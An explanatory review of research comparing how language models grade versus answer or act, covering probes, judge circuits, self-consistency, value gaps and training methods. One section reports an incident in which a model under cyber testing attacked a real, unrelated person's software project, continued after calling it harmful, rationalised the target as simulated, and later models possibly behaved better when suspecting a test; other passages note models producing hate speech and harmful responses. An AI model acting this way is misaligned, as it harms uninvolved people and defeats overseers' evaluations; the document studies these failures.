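In the addition problems, the correct sum appeared in the hidden states, but the verdict didn't reflect it. Gekhman and colleagues found a similar gap with facts. They tested answer probabilities, the probability of "True", and a linear probe that estimated from the model's hidden state whether a candidate answer was correct. They trained the probe on separate questions about the same four types of fact, mostly ones the model could answer. Each question was paired with a right answer and a wrong answer, both produced by the model.

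Their measure, K, is much like an AUROC calculated within each question: the share of pairs of a right and a wrong answer that a method puts in the right order. The probe had the highest average K in all 12 combinations of model and type of fact. Its average advantage over the best other method, which was always the probability of "True", was 40% in relative terms. It was 57% for Gemma-2-9B but only 14% for Llama-3-8B. The earlier example of the Volvo B58 bus shows how the probe can differ from the other two scores:

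| Candidate answer | Answer probability | Probability of "True" | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

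Only the probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones, but its scores can still lead to wrong verdicts. A program that accepted only answers with a probe score above 0.5 would reject all six, including both right ones.

On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model hadn't produced the right answer once in 1,000 attempts. This limits how much a better grader can improve a model's answers. On average, the models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time, and choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7%. When Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer to the candidates wherever it was missing, accuracy rose to 32.0%.

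The probe has one advantage in this comparison, because it was trained on labelled answers and the "True" prompt was not. A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses. The results therefore show that the hidden states contain more information about correctness than the verdicts do, but not that the model has a settled belief it fails to report. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a compatible result for small models on reasoning benchmarks, where a probe extracted good judgments from models that wrote poor answers.

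### From a shared judgment to different outputs

These findings suggest that a model can use the same knowledge differently for different outputs. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this idea within grading, using five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The models judged grammar, sentence similarity, logical entailment, reviews and pairs of answers. For each task, the researchers traced one circuit for a rating from 1 to 5 and another for a label such as Yes or No. The circuits shared a core in the middle and later layers, while other parts, mostly near the top, served only one format.

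If the core carries the judgment, its activations should have the same effect in either format. Feldhus and colleagues copied these activations from a run that led to a high rating into a run that would have ended in a negative label. In Qwen2.5-7B, this made the label positive in at least 99% of cases on four of the five tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, it worked in at most 25% of cases on any task. In Gemma-3-27B, it worked in 96.8% of cases for sentence similarity but no more than about 5% for the other tasks.

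Feldhus and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the parts that turn a judgment into a label, but they acknowledge that in those cases the core's activations might instead be specific to one format. The evidence for a shared judgment with separate outputs is therefore strong in Qwen2.5-7B and much weaker in the other models.

They also tested whether the core is separate from factual knowledge, which is closer to the contrast between grading and answering. Switching off the core made the ratings collapse. In Qwen2.5-7B, it also lowered accuracy on clinical questions from 78% to 48%, but switching off an equal number of random components lowered it further, to about 20%. In Gemma-3-12B, switching off the core did more harm than switching off random components, leaving accuracy at 18% rather than 56%. When the models had to complete a factual statement without seeing a candidate answer,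 switching off the core reduced recall in both Gemma models but not in the Qwen or Llama models. The overlap between grading and recall therefore depends on the model family, and even in Qwen2.5-7B the two are only partly separate.

Irrelevant cues can also affect the step from judgment to score. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added cues to answers without changing their content, such as a label attributing the answer to GPT-4 or GPT-2. For cases in which a cue clearly moved the score, they calculated the typical change in the model's hidden state. Adding this change to the hidden state for an answer without the cue reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it when the cue was present restored the original score. Random changes of the same size had about a tenth of the effect. Xu and colleagues claim only that the change is sufficient to move a score, because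 the bias may normally arise in another way.

### What small models can't show about large ones

Bertolazzi and colleagues found their circuits in models with at most 3.8 billion parameters that were adding single digits, and Bandyopadhyay's attention figures come from two models. Neither study can show how a frontier model grades a proof or a large change to a program. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B differed greatly in Feldhus and colleagues' tests despite their similar size, so there is no simple trend to extend to larger models. Outside researchers also usually lack access to the hidden states of the leading commercial models.

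Many graders now reason in writing before they give a verdict, which changes the computation that Bertolazzi and colleagues studied. If a grader writes "5 + 8 = 13", the sum becomes part of the text, and every layer can use it when the model processes the next tokens. The order of the layers no longer prevents the model from comparing the sum with the candidate answer. Reasoning won't help if the grader copies the faulty sum or never writes down the step it needs to check.

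In a large model, the behaviour these circuits would produce is easier to test than the circuits themselves. A grader that mainly compares numbers should catch an error that contradicts the conclusion but miss the same error when the solution repeats it throughout. If a frontier model missed the repeated errors, that would show a similar weakness, but it wouldn't prove that similar attention heads caused it.

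## Whether models follow the standards they grade by

Graders often apply standards rather than check for a right answer. For instance, they may decide whether an explanation is complete or whether an action would hurt someone. A model that applies such a standard well when grading may still break it when it writes or acts. To detect this, researchers need tasks in which the same standard applies to both roles.

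### Writing to a criterion, then judging by it

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral AI apply a concept in the same way in both roles. A concept here is a reusable rule, category or principle, such as Bayes' rule or myocardial infarction. Most of the tests follow the same steps:

1. The model reads a benchmark question and names a concept that the question relies on.
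2. It writes something with a specified property, such as a valid example of the concept, or a right answer to the question with faulty reasoning.
3. In a separate prompt, the same model judges whether the text has that property.
4. A program records 1 if the model says it does and 0 if not.

The method needs no answer key because the program compares the verdict only with the original instruction. In two of the 12 tests, the model instead rewrites a multiple-choice question so that another option becomes correct, then tries to solve it. Some models rewrote a question to make "none of the above" correct and then chose a different option.

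Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 3,951 tests covering 491 concepts. Because guessing succeeds more often on some tests than on others, they rescaled each agreement rate C by the rate p expected from chance:

$$C_{\text{adj}} = \frac{C-p}{1-p}$$

A score of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. The ten tests that end in a verdict gave these averages over all models:

| What the model had to write and then recognise | Agreement above chance |
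|---|---|
| An example with at least one wrong attribute | 0.91 |
| A valid example | 0.89 |
| A wrong answer with wrong reasoning | 0.79 |
| An example with true attributes | 0.78 |
| A list of true properties | 0.77 |
| An invalid example | 0.67 |
| A right answer with right reasoning | 0.66 |
| A list of true examples | 0.60 |
| A right answer with wrong reasoning | 0.58 |
| A right answer with incomplete reasoning | −0.08 |

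Models differed widely too. Gemini 3 and GPT-4o had almost perfect agreement on several tests about examples and attributes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse on closely related ones. In one failure, Gemini 2.5 described the six-yard line in a football stadium as clearly marked, frequently observed and strategically important. When grading, it then denied that all these attributes held.

A low score doesn't show which role went wrong. The score of −0.08 for incomplete reasoning corresponds to about 46% agreement, where chance would give 50%, but the prompt for this test contains a poor example. It presents "11 is the only one that isn't divisible by 2 or 3" as an incomplete reason for calling 11 prime. The reason is sufficient, because every composite number below 25 is divisible by 2 or 3. If a model followed this example and wrote brief but sufficient reasoning, grading that reasoning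 as complete would be correct but would still count as inconsistent.

### Consistency and medical mistakes

Mancoridis and Hitzig then asked whether the more consistent models were also more reliable. They used MedMistakes-Validated, a set of clinical cases in which physicians had confirmed that a model's response contained an error. For each model m and medical concept c, they calculated the share Y of these known mistakes that the model repeated. They related its expected value μ to the model's accuracy A on medical exam questions and its self-consistency score C:

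$$\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} = a + bA + kC$$

The estimated self-consistency coefficient, k, was 1.116. If two models are equally accurate on the exam questions but one scores 0.2 higher on self-consistency, the more consistent model's odds of repeating a known mistake are about 25% higher. Mancoridis and Hitzig call this the consistency dilemma because developers want a model's review of its work to match the way it did the work.

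The regression has 440 rows from ten models, but self-consistency varies mainly between models, so the evidence is closer to ten observations than to 440. The p-value was below one in a million when the calculation allowed only for similarities between rows about the same concept, but rose to 0.036 when it also allowed for similarities between rows from the same model. Even 0.036 is optimistic, because it assumes the estimate is normally distributed despite there being only ten models. A common correction, a t distribution with nine degrees of freedom, gives about 0.07. Four of the ten models also come from OpenAI, so they may not be independent cases.

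After Mancoridis and Hitzig removed the differences between models, the coefficient fell to 0.147 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.66). Within a single model, they found no significant tendency to repeat mistakes more often about the concepts it applied most consistently. The link across models could therefore come from something else that varies between them, such as age or training method.

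One possible explanation is that models tend to reply "yes". "Yes" is the consistent reply in all four tests of reasoning and in the test of valid examples, so a model that always said "yes" would score perfectly on them. Li and colleagues had avoided this problem by making "False" the consistent verdict about half the time. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't separated self-consistency from a tendency to say "yes".

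The test of incomplete reasoning adds to this suspicion, because the link weakened substantially when they left that test out. They say the test shows whether a model will write and then endorse poorly supported answers. They compare it to a common failure in triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, where a model gives roughly the right advice but omits a warning or a follow-up step. But the verdict counted as consistent in this test is that the reasoning is incomplete, so a high score means the model reported the gap. A model that notices gaps should omit fewer warnings, not more. A model that habitually says "yes" would score high even if it couldn't notice gaps.

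The result is still a useful warning against choosing a medical model because its grades agree with its own output, but it is not evidence that making a given model more consistent would cause more mistakes.

### Writing at a set level of skill

In *Generative-Evaluative Agreement*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a more demanding version of this loop, in which the model has to write at a specified level and not just with or without a property. They were developing a Python programming test that adapts to each student. Developers can check such a test before real students take it by having a model play the students, but the same model then grades the answers.

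Lee and colleagues created 150 imaginary students and gave each one a level from 0 to 1 on each of 24 skills. For each of six assignments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a student's levels and wrote code to match them, including deliberate errors and omissions. The same model then graded the code against a detailed rubric, without the intended levels in its prompt.

Intended and scored levels had a correlation of 0.698 across 7,788 pairs, so the scores accounted for about half (49%) of the variation in intended levels. When Lee and colleagues sorted the levels into eight bands, the score fell in the intended band 34.8% of the time and within one band of it 64.4% of the time. Scores averaged 0.059 above the intended level, and about 0.20 above it for skills the student was supposed to lack entirely.

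Agreement depended heavily on the skill. The correlation was 0.88 for code that checks a value before storing it, and −0.03 for polymorphism, which lets objects of different classes respond to the same command in their own ways. A check is easy to leave out and easy to spot, but it is much less clear how to write or grade polymorphism at level 0.4.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, did worse in the same simulation. Its scores were 0.31 too high on average. It gave complete beginners 44.8 points out of 100, compared with Sonnet's 19.8, and placed 88% of the students in the advanced group, compared with Sonnet's 24%.

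These errors could come from the writing, the grading or both. Let x be the intended level, w the level that the code really shows, and x̂ the score. Then

$$\hat{x} - x = (w - x) + (\hat{x} - w)$$

The first term on the right is the writer's error and the second is the grader's. Lee and colleagues observed only their sum. They attribute much of the inflation to the model's preference for its own text, but a model that can't write convincingly bad code would produce the same pattern even with a fair grader. People would have to grade some of the code to separate the two errors.

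The same equation shows that scores can match the intended levels even when both the writer and the grader are wrong. If the writer produces code at 0.4 when asked for 0.2, and the grader marks it 0.2 too low, the score matches the intended level exactly. A shared misconception can have the same effect. Suppose a model wrongly believes that skilled programmers let any part of a program change an object's data. It would write expert code that way and give it full marks, and it would write beginner code that protects the data and mark it down. The scores would match the intended levels, but real students who followed good practice would lose marks.

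Lee and colleagues think a model is unlikely to have exactly the same misconception when it answers and when it grades, because the two roles have been found to diverge in other ways. But both roles use the same weights, and they can share some errors even if they diverge elsewhere. The tests of Mancoridis and Hitzig can also miss a shared misconception, since a model that misunderstands a concept can write an example that fits its misunderstanding and then approve it.

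### Recognising harm and producing it

The standards that matter most for safety concern conduct, such as how models handle hate speech. Piot and Parapar (2025), in *Decoding Hate*, examined how seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, respond to hate speech, and discussed ways to keep models from generating it. Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, studied models as annotators and evaluators of hate speech. According to *Large Language Models as Detectors or Instigators of Hate Speech* (2025), models detected hate speech well in English and much less well in Ethiopian languages, yet every model tested would generate it with little resistance. Poor detection could help explain harmful output in the Ethiopian languages, but it can't explain such output in English, where the models detected hate speech well.

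To show that a model breaks its own standard, a study has to compare the model's judgement of a request with its response to the same request. *Prefix Probing* (2025) made this comparison for models including Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-8B. For about 5% of harmful requests, the model judged the request harmful but still gave a harmful response. *SDGO* (2025) used requests designed to get past safeguards and found a significant gap between judgement and response in almost all the models it tested. The most prominent kind of case was a harmful response to a request that the model had judged harmful.

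These comparisons used only harmful requests, so a model that labelled every request harmful would have judged them all correctly. Each harmful response would then count as a failure to act on knowledge, even though the model had not shown that it could tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding harmless requests on similar topics would test whether it can. The judging prompt also asks directly about harm, while the request itself does not.

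### Stated values and choices

Other researchers compare the values a model endorses with the values reflected in its choices or advice. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) used 15,000 questions, each with four possible actions that represent different values. When the prompt named a value and asked for the action that best fitted it, GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek models chose correctly 88.7% of the time on average. They did worse when the prompt told them to play a person who strongly endorses that value.

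The paper interprets this as a gap between knowing a value and acting on it. But the second task is also less well defined. A person who strongly values achievement might still put a sick relative before a promotion, which the scoring would count as an error. The models also acted only by picking from a list, which is close to answering a questionnaire.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) has models write advice instead. For each scenario, a model first states whether its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten basic values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. It then writes the advice twice, once immediately and once after four steps of structured reasoning. The paper argues that such reasoning can fail to make the advice match the stated values. Comparing the two requires judging which values the advice expresses, and that judgement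 can also be wrong.

*STONIC* (2026) examines when a model's ratings, choices and written text support the same claim about its values. The models' choices changed with the order of the options, and the values attributed to their text changed with the scorer. It concludes that the three kinds of evidence don't yet support a single description of a model's values. *Mind the Gap* (2026) likewise treats the gap between stated and revealed preferences as dependent on how researchers elicit them. Some of the apparent hypocrisy of models may therefore result from differences in how researchers measure their values.

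### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

A security incident in July 2026 led to a more direct comparison of what a model says with what it does. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In one run, it attacked a software project maintained by a real person with no connection to the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

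During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this belief explained its behaviour. On long tasks, a summary periodically replaces the earlier conversation so that the model doesn't run out of context. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue the task from each edited summary, with another program simulating the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

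After about four additions on average, most of Mythos 5's answers described the attack as harmful and outside the test. It still attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The six were Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception.

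This is better evidence about conduct than the questionnaires, because the models had to carry out a long task in which harm was not the topic. But the replays all started from one incident, with a summary that already contained a plan to attack, so the gap between what the models said and did doesn't show how often a model would start such an attack in a new situation. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to complete an attack on an outside target in 60% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% and GPT-5.5 in none.

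### Why statements and actions diverge

Missing knowledge could explain part of the original incident, since Mythos 5 may have concluded that its target was simulated. It can't explain the replays in which the model had a summary identifying the target as real, because when given the same summary and asked directly, it said the attack would cause harm.

The model may not have drawn that conclusion while it was working. In the runs where models attacked, their written reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. The explicit instruction not to attack also had a much larger effect than the facts about the maintainer. Mythos 5 attacked in every run when given only the facts, but in 12% of runs when the instruction was added. It could usually obey a stated prohibition but rarely worked one out from the facts. This resembles the grader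 in the physics example, which needed a criterion to point out the missing step.

In some runs, the model considered the harm and attacked anyway, which inattention doesn't explain. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engages in motivated reasoning, meaning that its wish to finish the task, or whatever plays that part in a model, influences what it concludes is acceptable. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real. One was that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant proved that the maintainer was an AI, though human programmers use such files too. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability is an unlikely cause. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that would let the task continue.

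That last observation is weaker than it seems. The maintainer was a person, so the only possible false conclusion was that the maintainer was simulated, and bad arguments for a true conclusion are easy to overlook. A fairer test would include cases where the target is simulated but treating it as real would help the model finish. A model that favours its task should then wrongly conclude that the target is real. The researchers also acknowledge that their evidence about training that rewards finishing tasks is indirect, and that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its actions.

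The models' reasons for stopping provide some further support for the view that they had different goals in context. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack in the 100 scenarios, its reasoning mainly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol mainly cited harm or the limits of the task. A model that stops only because an attack is difficult may well continue when the attack becomes easier.

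The direct question may also have prompted the approved answer. Asking whether an attack would harm a real person signals which consideration matters, much as a rubric does. The size of the gap depended on the wording. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. But Mythos 5's answers also depended on the evidence, because it usually didn't call the attack harmful until the summary contained several pieces of it. Its actions stayed the same even when the evidence changed its answers.

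For Mythos 5, the replays are therefore evidence against the explanations that the model lacked knowledge or that its answer was purely rehearsed. They are consistent with both a failure to consider harm during the task and a tendency to put the task first, and the two could reinforce each other. The studies of harmful requests and stated values distinguish these explanations less well because they didn't vary what the model knew while keeping the task the same.

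A model that recognises a test of its conduct may behave as it thinks it should rather than as it otherwise would. Opus 5.5 showed no gap in the replays, but it reasoned more often that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. In the 100 scenarios, the newer Anthropic models attacked far less than Mythos 5 and were much more likely to suspect such a test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better conduct and how much from recognising the test.

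## Training one role with the other

One reason a model can apply a standard when it grades and break it when it answers is that ordinary training never compares the two. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts $x_i$ with good outputs $y_i$ and adjust the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

One term in the training loss may raise the probability of "15" after "What is 7 + 8?", and another may raise the probability of "True" after "7 + 8 = 15, true or false?" No term contains both, so the loss doesn't penalise a contradiction between the two answers. Reinforcement learning rewards outputs instead of supplying them, but it also usually scores each output alone. Because the roles share weights, training one can improve the other, but it can also harm it, as Bandyopadhyay's fine-tuning did.

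Training a model on correct examples in both roles may not make its answers and grades agree. In the RankAlign study, Rodriguez and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B to name correct categories and to reply Yes when asked about them. The correlation between answer probabilities and grades rose from 0.764 to 0.867 over all candidates but fell from 0.548 to 0.400 among the correct candidates.

### Training on cases where the roles agree

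The simplest remedy is to let agreement choose the training data. In consistency fine-tuning, Li and colleagues had a model answer questions and grade its answers, discarded every case in which the two conflicted, and trained the model on the rest. With $T_A$ and $T_G$ as the answering and grading prompts and s as the verdict, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{agree}} = -\sum_{(q,y,s)\ \text{in agreement}} \big[\log p_\theta(y \mid T_A(q)) + \log p_\theta(s \mid T_G(q,y))\big]$$

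The method needs no correctness labels, and the trained model can produce new examples for another round. Over three rounds, the average consistency of Alpaca-30B, an open model from 2023, rose from 65.1% to 94.1%. (The 60% starting point in the paper's abstract comes from an arithmetic test without written reasoning.) The gain depended on filtering out the conflicting cases. Training on all the cases left consistency at 63.4%.

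Accuracy also rose, from an average of 0.80 to 0.88 for grades and from 0.64 to 0.74 for answers across the six tasks. Li and colleagues attribute this to better data, because an answer that passes the model's own check is more likely to be right. On trivia, answers in cases where the two roles agreed were about 10 points more accurate than the others. If one role is much stronger, the cases where they agree mostly reflect that role, and only the weaker one improves.

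The filter works less well when the model is poor at both answering and grading. With the smaller Alpaca-7B, consistency on rewriting sentences in a given style rose from 0.607 to 0.822, but the quality of the rewrites fell from 0.612 to 0.598.

### Reordering the grades

Consistency fine-tuning uses only answers the model actually gives. RankAlign also covers less likely answers by comparing candidates in pairs. Take two questions with a candidate answer each, and call the pair with the higher answer probability w and the other l. The loss trains the model to be more ready to say Yes to w:

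$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RankAlign}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid T_G(q_w,y_w)) - \log p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid T_G(q_l,y_l))\big]\Big)$$

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss reacts to the difference. The loss is near zero when the grades are in the right order by a wide margin. Rodriguez and colleagues skip pairs whose answer probabilities are too close to rank reliably.

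The correlation rose by an average of 0.318 across all tasks and models. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B. The last two columns show how accurate it is to label a candidate answer right if it is among the model's 100 most likely answers and wrong otherwise.

| Task | Correlation before | Correlation after | Top-100 accuracy before | Top-100 accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category membership | 0.764 | 0.942 | 83.7% | 83.8% |
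| Synonyms in context | 0.584 | 0.766 | 77.7% | 51.1% |
| Last word of a passage | 0.061 | 0.600 | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| Trivia | 0.194 | 0.568 | 88.6% | 44.5% |

After training, the model also approved fewer correct trivia answers, 39.8% instead of 63.7%. The training loss is based only on grades, but training also made the answers worse because both roles share the same weights. Rodriguez and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy as mild, which is a better description of their Llama models than of Gemma.

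RankAlign also uses raw answer probability as the standard for grades, without correcting for frequency. In the earlier heart-attack example, it would train the agent to grade "cardiac arrest" above "myocardial infarction", though the second was four times as likely to be right.

### Reordering the answers

The 2026 method of Rodriguez and colleagues, FLORA, reverses the direction and corrects for frequency, following their theorem about coherent agents. It compares two answers to the same question, where y⁺ has clearly higher log-odds of a Yes verdict than y⁻, and trains the model to rank them the same way when answering:

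$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FLORA}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y^+) - s(y^-)\big) + \lambda_A \mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}} + \lambda_G \mathcal{L}_{\text{verdicts}}$$

$$s(y) = \log p_\theta(y \mid T_A(q)) - \log c(y)$$

Here c(y) is the probability of y given either no question or a request for a wrong answer. The other two terms are ordinary fine-tuning losses on labelled examples, one for correct answers and one for correct verdicts, and the λ values set their weights. FLORA therefore needs some correctness labels, unlike consistency fine-tuning.

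The table gives AUROC for the corrected answer scores, followed by their correlation with the verdicts.

| Task and model | Untrained | Labels only | Consistency fine-tuning | RankAlign | FLORA, no question | FLORA, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, Gemma-2-9b | 0.782 / 0.355 | 0.744 / 0.295 | 0.587 / 0.008 | 0.749 / 0.299 | 0.851 / 0.628 | 0.608 / 0.344 |
| IFEval, Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.693 / 0.215 | 0.731 / 0.241 | 0.698 / 0.224 | 0.754 / 0.328 | 0.796 / 0.433 | 0.660 / 0.447 |
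| HumanEval, Gemma-4-31b | 0.729 / 0.224 | 0.845 / 0.285 | 0.749 / 0.490 | 0.869 / 0.409 | 0.922 / 0.668 | 0.942 / 0.763 |
| HumanEval, Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.657 / 0.304 | 0.941 / 0.563 | 0.926 / 0.535 | 0.902 / 0.695 | 0.832 / 0.589 | 0.889 / 0.685 |
| Category members, Gemma-2-9b | 0.812 / 0.480 | 0.881 / 0.640 | 0.853 / 0.508 | 0.916 / 0.752 | 0.925 / 0.738 | 0.923 / 0.722 |
| Category members, Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.735 / 0.429 | 0.826 / 0.486 | 0.801 / 0.566 | 0.882 / 0.704 | 0.873 / 0.694 | 0.882 / 0.694 |

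FLORA's better version had the highest AUROC in four rows and tied with RankAlign in one. On HumanEval with Qwen, it scored below all three other training methods. RankAlign had slightly higher correlations on category members with both models. Choosing the better of two versions also makes FLORA look better, because the wrong-answer version made both models worse at ranking IFEval responses than they were before training. IFEval had only 20 test prompts, so FLORA's lead of about four points over RankAlign with Qwen is uncertain.

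Much of the improvement in correlation remained when Rodriguez and colleagues removed the frequency correction from the training loss but kept it at test time. Without the correction in the loss, Gemma reached 0.611 on IFEval, compared with 0.628 for full FLORA and 0.355 for the untrained model. The correction mattered more on HumanEval, where it raised the correlation from 0.602 to 0.763. The labels and the rule of comparing answers to the same question may account for much of the improvement that the correction does not explain.

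All these scores concern the ranking of fixed candidates. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown any improvement in the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely token. Someone who asks a question and reads one reply might therefore notice no difference.

### Which role should teach

RankAlign and FLORA both copy an ordering from one role to the other, so the accuracy of the role that supplies the ordering limits the result. Suppose a model's grades correctly order 90 out of 100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, while its answer probabilities correctly order 70. Copying the grades perfectly would raise the answer probabilities to 90. Copying the answer probabilities perfectly would lower the grades to 70, and the grades would then be wrong on at least 20 pairs they had ordered correctly before. The roles would agree completely in either case, so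 a measure of agreement couldn't show which had happened.

A mild version of this occurred on category membership. The AUROC of Gemma-2-2B's grades fell from 0.970 to 0.935 when RankAlign fitted them to the answer probabilities. When Rodriguez and colleagues instead fitted the answer probabilities to the grades, top-100 accuracy rose from 83.7% to 90.2%, though the correlation improved less. On synonyms, this reversed version lowered both the correlation and the grades' AUROC.

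Rodriguez and colleagues suggested in 2025 that answer probabilities may be a better guide than grades because they come more directly from a model's original training on text. For FLORA, they chose tasks where the grades were more accurate, and excluded any model whose grades had an AUROC of 0.65 or less on a task. FLORA also drops a pair if a label shows that the lower-graded answer is right or the higher-graded one is wrong. Without labels, training could pass those grading errors on to the answers.

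### The model as its own reward

A model's grades can also serve as the reward for its own training. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024) made this idea prominent with a loop of three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. The same model scores them, and a program pairs higher-scoring answers with lower-scoring ones.
3. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that uses such pairs, makes the preferred answers more likely relative to the others. The updated model then starts the loop again.

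Each round was meant to improve both roles. The loop raised Llama 2 70B's win rate by about ten points on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 grader compares a model's replies with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran the loop on the smaller Mistral-7B-Instruct. The win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4% over three rounds, but the replies became almost twice as long. Corrected for the grader's preference for long replies, the win rate rose only from 23.5% to 24.0%.

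### The score implied by preference training

DPO gives a model a second way to score answers, which needs no grading prompt. If π is the model after training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the version before training, the implied reward for answer y to question q is

$$r(q,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid q)}$$

The full formula has another term, but it depends only on q, so it cancels when we compare two answers to the same question. The implied reward is positive for answers that training made more likely and negative for those it made less likely. Dividing by the reference probability removes much of the effect of length and common phrasing, somewhat as FLORA's correction does. But because the implied reward measures a change in probability, it is zero for a right answer that had a probability of 0.5 both before and after training.

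If a model has learned one standard from its preferences, its implied reward and its verdicts as a grader should rank answers the same way. Zhou and colleagues tested this during self-rewarding training of Mistral-7B. In every round, the two rankings disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance.

This is weaker evidence of a conflict between two standards than it seems, because the model's verdicts were only about 50% accurate on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two replies. A grader that guesses will disagree with any other score half the time, so the result may show only that this small model could hardly grade. It can't establish that a capable grader would have the same mismatch.

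Zhou and colleagues then trained the two scores to agree. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbf{1}\{\text{both prefer the same answer}\}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}}$$

The first term uses a pair for DPO only if the implied reward and the verdict agree on it. The second pulls each preference towards the other when the other's confidence passes a threshold of 0.7. Over three rounds, the length-corrected win rate of Mistral-7B rose from 10.8% to 24.9%, while ordinary self-rewarding left it at about 10.7%. Removing the consistency term from the last round still gave 22.7%, so much of the gain came from something else, perhaps the better grading prompts or the selection of pairs. Accuracy on school mathematics didn't change, so the improvement was in how often a GPT-4 grader preferred the model's answers.

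### Outside checks on the grader

More recent systems that use one model in both roles usually tie its grades to something outside the model. In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its open model Kimi K2 partly on the model's own comparisons of its replies to tasks that have no checkable answer, such as creative writing. The company first used preference data, some of it from people, to teach the model to grade. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the grader on tasks whose answers a program could check, on the theory that accuracy learned there would carry over to subjective judgments.

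*AudioRSI* (2026) adds the outside check to the reward itself. A model that reasons about audio writes K lines of reasoning for a question, and a copy of the same model compares them in pairs. Each line of reasoning earns

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha \times (\text{share of comparisons won})$$

The outcome term depends on whether the final answer is right. The model's own judgement mainly distinguishes between lines of reasoning that reach equally good answers, so a bad judgement does limited harm as long as α is small.

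In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) worked on proofs, which are harder to grade because they have no final answer for a program to check. When a model was asked to write a proof and assess it in one reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separately trained grader easily found flaws. They had trained that grader on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. Another model checked whether the errors the grader reported were real, because the grader could otherwise have earned full reward by guessing the right score and inventing the reasons.

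They then trained the proof writer to grade itself honestly. It wrote a proof and a self-assessment, and its reward, if the format was correct, was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

Here s is the trained grader's score for the proof, s′ is the score the writer gave itself, and m is the quality of the written assessment. With a perfect assessment (m = 1), a sound proof that the writer grades correctly earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the writer admits that it is worthless and nothing if the writer calls it perfect. The writer therefore earns more by admitting an error than by denying it, and still more by fixing it.

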